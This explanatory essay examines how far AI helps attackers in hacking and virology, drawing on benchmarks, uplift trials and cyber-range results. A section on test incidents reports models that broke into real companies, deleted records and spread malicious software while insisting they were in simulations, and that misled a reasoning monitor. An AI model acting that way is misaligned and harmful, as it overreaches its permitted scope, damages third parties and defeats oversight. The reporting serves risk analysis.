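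AI may do less to make up for a lack of practical skill than for a lack of knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI beat expert baselines on several computer-based tests, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns of a large gap between describing a dangerous design and carrying it out.

Sotos's own figures are just as sensitive to other barriers. About 180,000 people published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If knowledge alone let each of them end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year, civilisation would have an even chance of ending within 3.8 years. If an attack also cost $1 billion, only the world's 2,755 or so billionaires and their families could afford it, and the 3.8 years would become 251.

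If those 180,000 people had had this power since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Its survival is some evidence that knowledge alone isn't enough, or that fewer than one expert in a million would try to use that power in a given year.

An average can also obscure the risk from one very dangerous person. If one of the billionaires had a 15% chance of ending civilisation each year, Sotos's 251 years would fall to 4.2. Experts and novices may also differ in how malicious they are, although the invented example treats them as the same. Employers can screen experts, and years of training probably put off some people who want to do harm quickly. But someone determined enough might become an expert in order to do harm, or recruit one.

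Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as a group that, despite limited expertise, attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. But some of its members had graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, so the attack is better evidence of what a moderately skilled group can do than of what a novice could.

### Are particular abilities easier to test?

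Hendrycks and colleagues recommended specific abilities as clearer measures of progress and risk than general intelligence. Only months later, they published an AGI score, which shows that general intelligence can be measured to some extent. But the score leaves out professional know-how, so two AIs could both get 57 even if only one knew enough virology to help an attacker.

A test of a single ability can be much closer to the danger people worry about than a test of general intelligence. The appendix of *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes testing whether amateurs, working in a safely isolated setting, can create powerful biological or cyber weapons with an AI. This trial would measure several barriers at once, because an amateur who understood every answer but couldn't do the practical work would still fail. Its realism would also make it hard to run safely, so researchers normally use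 harmless substitutes and then have to judge how similar they are to the real task.

Tests also find only the dangers that testers think of. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which gives an early list of dangerous abilities, says that testing a model reveals less about risks that depend mainly on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy. For example, if thousands of companies gradually handed their decisions to AI, people could lose control of a large part of the economy even if none of the models scored alarmingly high on hacking or virology. A measure of general ability could give some warning that AI was becoming capable enough for this, so it is worth keeping alongside the specific tests.

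### Beating the experts and helping the novices

Outperforming the best experts and helping novices are separate abilities, and an AI can have either without the other. A patient tutor with the knowledge of an average biology graduate could teach a beginner a lot, but would have nothing to teach a professor. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any human can, but a beginner might have no idea what to do with them.

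Uplift is how much better a person performs with an AI than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Novice uplift matters most when the worry is that more people will be able to attack, as with terrorism and ordinary crime. Expert uplift, the improvement for someone already trained, could make an existing weapons programme or hacking team faster and more ambitious.

An AI that surpasses all the experts could make discoveries that no person would have made, even with help. This matters most for competition between states and for automated AI research. If an AI could design much better AI by itself, its ability to explain its work to a beginner would matter little.

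Lists of dangerous abilities sometimes combine these thresholds. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, the entry for AI development covers both a model that could build new AI systems from scratch and one that makes human developers significantly more productive. The second ability, expert uplift, could arrive years before the first. If a company reported only that its model had the "AI development" ability, readers wouldn't know which of the two it had.

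### Does novice or expert uplift matter more?

The main argument for concentrating on novices is that there are so many of them. If malice is equally rare among novices and experts, nearly all malicious people are novices. Even if each has only a small chance of success, together they could pose more danger than the experts do.

Those who prefer to focus on experts reply that experts will usually benefit first, because they know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and can already do the practical work. By the time a trial shows novices completing a difficult project, people with some training may have had serious help for a year or more, so novice uplift would be a late warning. Several known attackers had training. US investigators blamed the deadly anthrax letters of 2001 on a senior government biodefence researcher.

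Experts won't always benefit first, since an AI with only basic knowledge can help beginners but not experts. But it is unlikely to get a beginner through a whole project that experts find hard. Expert uplift is therefore a better early warning for the most difficult attacks than for simple ones.

The answer can also depend on how researchers measure uplift. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a task from 1% to 10%, and an expert's from 50% to 65%. The novice's chance has grown tenfold and the expert's only 1.3-fold, but the expert has gained 15 percentage points and the novice nine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that states may get less relative uplift because they are already very capable, but that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff and advanced equipment.

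The same paper distinguishes several kinds of attacker other than typical novices and states. Lone attackers mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from AI, and still face practical limits. Organised groups can pool their skills, so what one member learns may be all the group lacked. Insiders can bypass checks that would stop an outsider, which makes an AI's own safeguards less effective. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups and levels of expertise.

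This would require more trials with experts, who are harder to study than complete beginners because they differ more from one another. A group of experts might include both a recent graduate and a virologist with 20 years' experience. Researchers could get round this by comparing each expert's performance on one task with AI and a similar task without it, varying which comes first. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic was the only company running expert uplift trials in biology, but its trials were not standardised and outsiders could not replicate them.

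Expert uplift is also what legitimate scientists want from AI. A company that restricted its model as soon as experts benefited would start preventing misuse early, but it would also withhold the model from people developing vaccines. Waiting until novices succeeded would let those researchers use the model for longer, but the company might act only after the model had already helped trained attackers.

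## Why is hacking a domain of concern?

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider steal data, take over a computer or shut it down. Finding a serious flaw and working out how to exploit it usually takes rare skill and a lot of patience. This scarcity protects people, because a gang with one good hacker has to choose whom to attack, and most organisations aren't worth the hacker's time. An AI with the same skill could run as thousands of copies, so a gang that could pay for the computing power could search thousands of organisations for flaws at once, including many that were safe only because hackers ignored them.

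Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. In March 2025 they thought only governments and a few highly skilled hackers could mount sophisticated attacks on it. Their example was Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. They expected AI to enable individuals to carry out such attacks.

### Slow repairs and hidden attackers

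Developers normally fix a software flaw by sending out a patch, an update that replaces the faulty code. A phone can install one overnight, but the operators of a power station often can't, because the system may have to keep running, the developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. Hendrycks and colleagues call this delay "patch lag". It can last for years or even decades, during which anyone who learns of the flaw can exploit it.

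Attackers may also be hard to identify. Fear of retaliation helps deter governments from attacking one another's infrastructure, but only if the victim can work out who attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could make attacks harder to trace, which would make them more tempting and could turn an incident into a conflict between great powers. This is speculative, since investigators can use AI too.

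Hacking also matters if the attacker is the AI itself. A developer can normally stop a misbehaving model by shutting down the computers it runs on. A model that was very good at hacking, unlike one that only knew a lot about virology, might get round this by copying itself onto other people's computers and stealing money to pay for more. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking.

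### How good is AI at hacking?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small company with weak defences. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre.

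AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have solved the hardest of these, which has stronger security and whose designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both models succeeded in every run that finished, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that such progress changes the risks for every organisation.

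AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary users would find these abilities harder to access. The result also doesn't show how the models compare with the best human hackers.

AI has also become good at finding flaws in real software. By July 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws by itself across a very wide range of programs. Genewein and colleagues cite AI work on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In October, developers disclosed so many critical flaws in popular software that people called the month "Black October".

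Attackers use AI as well. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covering seven kinds of misuse, including hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found an automated attack on a government that used open-source AI agents.

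These cases are weaker evidence about how much AI helps, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have managed without it. Anthropic also sees only the misuse of its own models. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no record with any AI company.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders have to find and fix every flaw in a network, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a network has 500 flaws and its owners fix 99% of them, leaving five. If an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each of these, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

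For this reason, and because of patch lag, Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI favours attackers of critical infrastructure. Their policy depends on this conclusion because they would let a dual-use technology spread freely if it favoured defenders, but not if it favoured attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

The usual reply is that defenders can use AI first. Developers have the full code and can search it for flaws before release. If attackers then search with a similar AI, most of the flaws they would have found will already be fixed, so the 30% in the example is probably too high. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this reply, agreeing that software with frequent updates, such as a web browser, can be more resilient.

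Researchers disagree about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis by Potter and colleagues, who argue that it does, and an experiment by Balassone and colleagues, who found no statistical advantage for attackers when defenders also had AI. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who include Balassone, say that the experiment refutes the analysis. That claim is too strong, because failing to detect an advantage doesn't prove that there is none, and many real defenders, such as a small water company, may have no AI at all.

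AI can also make things worse for a while even if only defenders use it to look for flaws. The average number of known flaws waiting for a patch, $N$, is

$$N=\lambda T$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of flaws that come to light each month and $T$ is the number of months it takes to install a patch. Suppose a company learns of 10 serious flaws a month in its software and takes two months to patch each one. It will have 20 waiting on average. If AI raises the number of discoveries to 100 a month, 200 will be waiting, unless the company can cut its patching time to six days. The flaws should eventually become scarcer, but a company that patches slowly has to get through a dangerous period first.

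Known flaws are especially dangerous because a published fix can reveal where the flaw was, and developers sometimes publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit this delay. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. It turned published fixes into working attacks on six versions of a web browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the browser has over 200 million users.

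This weakens the defenders' case, since a browser is a standard example of software that updates quickly. But the developers already had fixes for all of these flaws, and they could shorten the delay. Lambert (2026) also points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a working attack is only one step towards doing harm.

Predictions about the overall effect have varied widely. In April 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. In August the signatories of an industry letter expected AI to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead, but they also thought AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

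Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 had similar ability and anyone had been able to download it for over a month, yet little seemed to have changed. After Black October, Lambert largely stood by this, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" understated the cost and disruption of repairing so much software. Emergency response teams were under strain, but Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working.

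A month or two without a disaster is evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is better evidence about popular software, whose developers can respond quickly, than about infrastructure, where an attacker might take longer and the flaws will still be there next year. The advantage probably goes to defenders if they can install patches within days and to attackers if patching takes years. The concern about infrastructure still rests mostly on how slowly operators patch, and there are few documented AI attacks to test it against.

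### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some flaws are in the mathematics that software relies on. Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages by using mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a quick solution to one of these problems, every product that relies on it is at risk, and organisations have to replace the method. An attacker who has already stored encrypted messages may still be able to read them after the replacement.

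In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers announced that they had used Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on two cryptographic methods. One was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was a simplified version of the most widely used cipher. Anthropic said neither attack affected systems in use.

A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't consider these an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also moved the replacement of their own cryptography, which had been several years away, up to the first half of 2027.

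The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. But these methods may have problems of their own. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that earlier the same week Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption standards. Independent cryptographers considered it impractical, and the companies say it is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced on 5 December. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) sensibly concludes that organisations should be able to switch methods easily instead of trusting any single one.

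The US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster transition on 2 December, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes how the agency then disputed reports that it had asked the labs to pause their code-breaking research.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found the weaknesses separately within months, which supports her argument, since a third might do the same and tell nobody. But outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are, because the details are secret.

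### How long can anyone restrict access?

AI companies reserve some of their strongest hacking models for approved users, but this prevents misuse only while attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) identifies GLM-5.3 as the best of them.

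The estimate comes from an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview, also released in April, scored 165, and the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests, so small differences may not mean much.

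Other measurements give different gaps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Axios noted in August that Z.ai had reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 on a benchmark that tests whether models can find known flaws, ahead of leading American models. But a model can be good at finding flaws and still struggle with a long attack on a whole network, so the broader estimates are more useful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

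The gap has lasted, but the models anyone can download keep improving. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November with an Anthropic model from June. The two did about equally well on three new ranges, though neither could complete AISI's hardest one. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra will appear around March or April 2027. Its developer won't be able to recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards.

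Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious people, and that organisations should prepare for attacks instead. But a six-month delay is still worthwhile if defenders use it. A browser's developers could find and fix many flaws in that time, though a water company that takes five years to replace its software would gain much less. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about organisations like the water company.

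### When models attacked real systems during tests

In 2026 several companies discovered that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during hacking tests. Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each one, testers told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and asked it to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. A mistake in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, left the model connected to the real internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

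The models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed this was allowed because the company shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet, then realised that it was wrong and stopped. When Anthropic reran this model from earlier points in the episode, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

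Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers rely on, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, to find out whether this belief explained the model's actions. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it didn't stop until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding hours of work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

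Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. In a simulated repeat of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

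Other organisations had similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models hacked another AI company, and OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

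AISI had an incident too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a faulty set-up, and that the model then took unauthorised actions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these as sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work.

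The models weren't trying to escape in the four incidents that Anthropic examined. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also searched about 481 million records of tests and training without finding another case as serious. But most of those runs presumably involved no instruction to hack anything, so the search is weaker evidence of how often a model would misbehave if it had both the instruction and the opportunity.

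The incidents illustrate how an AI could do serious harm without rebelling. It would only have to be capable, be connected to the outside world and care too little about whether its target was real. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would have caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

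### Is there a cybersecurity superintelligence?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use the term "cybersecurity superintelligence" for an AI that "surpasses the best humans across virtually all cyber disciplines". It must do this in every kind of industry and under realistic conditions, such as incomplete information and opponents who adapt. This is much narrower than superintelligence but still demanding, because the disciplines range from analysing unfamiliar programs to breaking codes and attacking hardware.

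Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, a company that develops hacking AI, and much of their evidence comes from testing their own tools. One of these, CAI, competed against human experts on 54 hacking puzzles. It was 11 times as fast overall and cost $109 to run, compared with an estimated $17,218 for the experts' time. The results are less impressive when broken down by puzzle difficulty.

| Difficulty | CAI, hours | People, hours |
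|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 0.3 | 236.9 |
| Easy | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Medium | 8.3 | 98.3 |
| Hard | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Insane | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| **Total** | **31.3** | **355.0** |

The people spent two-thirds of their time on the easiest puzzles, which suggests that the clock sometimes ran while they were doing something else. On the two hardest levels combined, people took 12.7 hours and CAI took 15.3. People were also faster at code-breaking and at one other type of puzzle. In 2025, CAI won a competition with a $50,000 prize. Its best position in another was 22nd out of 8,129 teams, which is excellent but well short of surpassing the best humans.

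A later tool helps an AI plan by calculating how an attacker and a defender would respond to each other. In 44 tests, it raised the success rate from 20% to about 43%. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues take this as evidence of strategic reasoning beyond the human level, but they compared the AI with one that lacked the tool, not with the best human hackers.

Their paper dates from February 2026, and newer models are much better. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended network by itself. Code-breaking was CAI's worst category, but unreleased models have found weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed, or at least had never published. AI may therefore already surpass the best humans in part of one discipline. No published test has compared a system with the best humans across virtually all hacking disciplines, so no system has yet been shown to meet the definition. Such a test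 would need a different human expert for each discipline, because no single hacker is the best at all of them.

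## Why is virology a domain of concern?

Protecting people from a new disease takes much longer than fixing a flaw in a web browser. Developers can send a browser repair to millions of computers overnight, but scientists have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, and then nurses have to inject people one at a time. The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. This was far faster than for any earlier vaccine, but more than a million people died in the meantime.

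A virus makes more of itself. If an outbreak starts with 10 people and the total number infected doubles every week, it reaches about 10,000 after ten weeks and 10 million after twenty. By contrast, an attacker who wants to poison twice as many people needs roughly twice as much poison. People who worry about AI and biology focus on virology because viruses can spread this way, and because most other branches of biology, such as botany, offer no obvious way to kill millions of people.

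So far, few people have had the skill to start a pandemic. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an article that Hendrycks co-wrote, says that there are a few hundred virologists from top programmes and that none has felt inclined to start one. It argues that if AI gave their skills to hundreds of millions of people, the probability of someone deliberately releasing a virus would grow by orders of magnitude. The increase depends partly on whether a chatbot can pass on such skill, which people dispute.

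### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A baker can feel when the dough is ready, and a virologist can often see that cells are unhealthy before any measurement shows it. Scientists have published a great deal about viruses, but a beginner who reads all of it will probably still fail in the laboratory, for reasons the papers don't mention.

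Some of this knowledge is advice that an experienced colleague could explain in a minute but nobody has put in a textbook. The rest is manual skill, which, like riding a bicycle, is hard to learn from an explanation. An AI that has read thousands of papers and forum posts might be very good at giving the unwritten advice. It would have more trouble teaching manual skill, although it could look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. How much AI helps therefore depends on whether beginners fail for lack of advice or lack of manual skill.

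### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 SecureBio, a research organisation that works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory advice that isn't written down. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other virologists reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and the organisers removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. They also left out some material they considered too hazardous. The final test has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

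The organisers then gave virologists questions that matched their own specialties, and the virologists scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, also outperformed the median virologist, though no test could measure this until more than a year later.

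The virologists' score of 22.1% is low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and a person has to pick out every correct one and no others. If every question had seven statements and the chance of judging each one correctly was the same, somebody who scored 22.1% would be right about 81% of the statements, and o3 about 89%. The AI's lead is real, but much smaller than "twice as good as the experts" suggests. The virologists also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't ask a colleague, as many of them normally would.

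The answer key is a consensus among a few virologists. SecureBio therefore interprets the result as the wisdom of the crowd, since a model trained on the whole field's writing is good at predicting what a group of specialists would agree on. Using such a model is much like consulting a department full of helpful colleagues. The result doesn't show that the model would identify something the whole department had missed. A model that did so would lose marks for disagreeing with the key, and SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with it.

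A high score on the test suggests that a model could help somebody who was stuck, whatever they were trying to do. The score doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, because the test covers methods that researchers use every day.

Other biology tests gave similar results. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models on eight tests in subjects such as genetics, molecular biology and virology. The best score on the text-only virology questions more than quadrupled between late 2022 and April 2025, and several models matched or passed the experts on other difficult tests. Epoch AI, using some of the same data, found that models scored below the expert baselines on most such tests in early 2023 but soon approached perfect scores. The Virology Capabilities Test was one of the few on which models could still improve substantially.

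### Are the newer models superhuman virologists?

Beating 94% of virologists at answering troubleshooting questions would make o3 an Expert at that task on the Levels of AGI scale (90th percentile or above). It would not make o3 an Expert at virology as a whole, because most virology happens in a laboratory.

Later models have done better. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it outperformed every virologist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a slightly higher score for OpenAI's next flagship model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the highest scores.

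| Who took the test | Score | Share of virologists outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | About 54% | All |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% | Not given |
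| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 59% | Not given |

Small differences in this table mean very little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59% and another model's fell from 59% to 55%.

Outperforming every virologist who took the test doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is at the Superhuman level, because the best virologists may not have taken it. If an AI beat 40 randomly chosen virologists, that would show with 95% confidence only that it was better than about 93% of the field, which is still the Expert level. Percentiles also depend on how many questions each person answered. On another SecureBio test, which covers very rare biological knowledge, the only expert to outscore GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

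### Novices at a computer

These scores measure how well a model answers an evaluator's well-written questions. A beginner has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer, so the scores don't show what a beginner can do with the model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested this at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people who could program typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. The tasks were difficult, and people had up to 13 hours for the longest.

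In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the percentage of correct answers slightly more than tripled. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than the 22.2% scored by experts who had no AI.

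The novices using AI would have done even better by copying its answers. On its own, o3 had scored 43.8% on the same test, and on most of the tests, models working alone beat the novices who used them. About 83% of the novices tried to check the AI's answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Although checking is usually sensible, someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones may replace a good answer with a worse one. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

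There were exceptions. Novices with AI beat the best model on a set of very hard general biology questions. On one long virology exercise, AI made no clear difference, possibly because everyone had received a paper that explained much of the answer. The question-and-answer results come from only ten people, so a different ten might have done noticeably better or worse.

### Novices in a laboratory

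In the summer of 2025, a non-profit called Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners do practical biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

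Everybody then had eight weeks, or 39 four-hour sessions, to complete five tasks of the kind involved in building a virus. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions on how to reach it. The virus was harmless and couldn't reproduce by itself. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

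The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it did so.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
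| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The P value for the main result was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time by luck. The trial therefore gave no evidence that AI helped people finish.

The study did give some evidence that AI helped participants get further. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew cells, compared with 63% of those without. A difference that large would be unlikely to occur by chance in a single comparison, but it is less surprising when researchers make several.

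Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the same people attempted all the steps and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. A modest early lead would therefore carry over into later steps. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI was a hindrance) to 2.62.

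A few people also seem to have been much better at this work than the rest. If success at each core task were independent, only about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three, but 5.2% and 6.6% did. This is partly because people had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. These few people probably matter more for misuse than the average novice does, but there were only nine of them, far too few to show whether AI helps people like them.

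A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more positive result. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) reports that ten employees without laboratory experience tried a three-day biology exercise, half of them with one of OpenAI's models. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance alone would favour the AI group by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

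### Why do the tests and the laboratory disagree?

The Active Site trial is good evidence against AI having an enormous effect but weak evidence against a moderate one, partly because so few people completed it. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but only nine of the 153 participants did. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants can reverse the result. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

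Manual skill is another likely reason. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because copying someone's hand movements is easier than following a description of them. An AI model's instructions may also refer to things that aren't there. While preparing the Los Alamos pilot, researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could process video of the laboratory. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The final pilot used a different model, which made fewer such mistakes.

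But manual skill can't explain everything. Among the core tasks, AI helped most clearly with growing cells, even though that depends heavily on a practised eye and careful hands. Beginners found it fairly easy even without AI, though experts had expected it to be hard for them. Assembling DNA was the only task at which the AI group did worse, even though it is partly a puzzle that people can solve at a computer. The models often got the puzzle wrong, so at least some of the failure came from their lack of knowledge.

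The novices may not have used the models well either. Everybody had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though pictures are often the quickest way to show what has gone wrong. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The AI group's opinion of AI also fell over the weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

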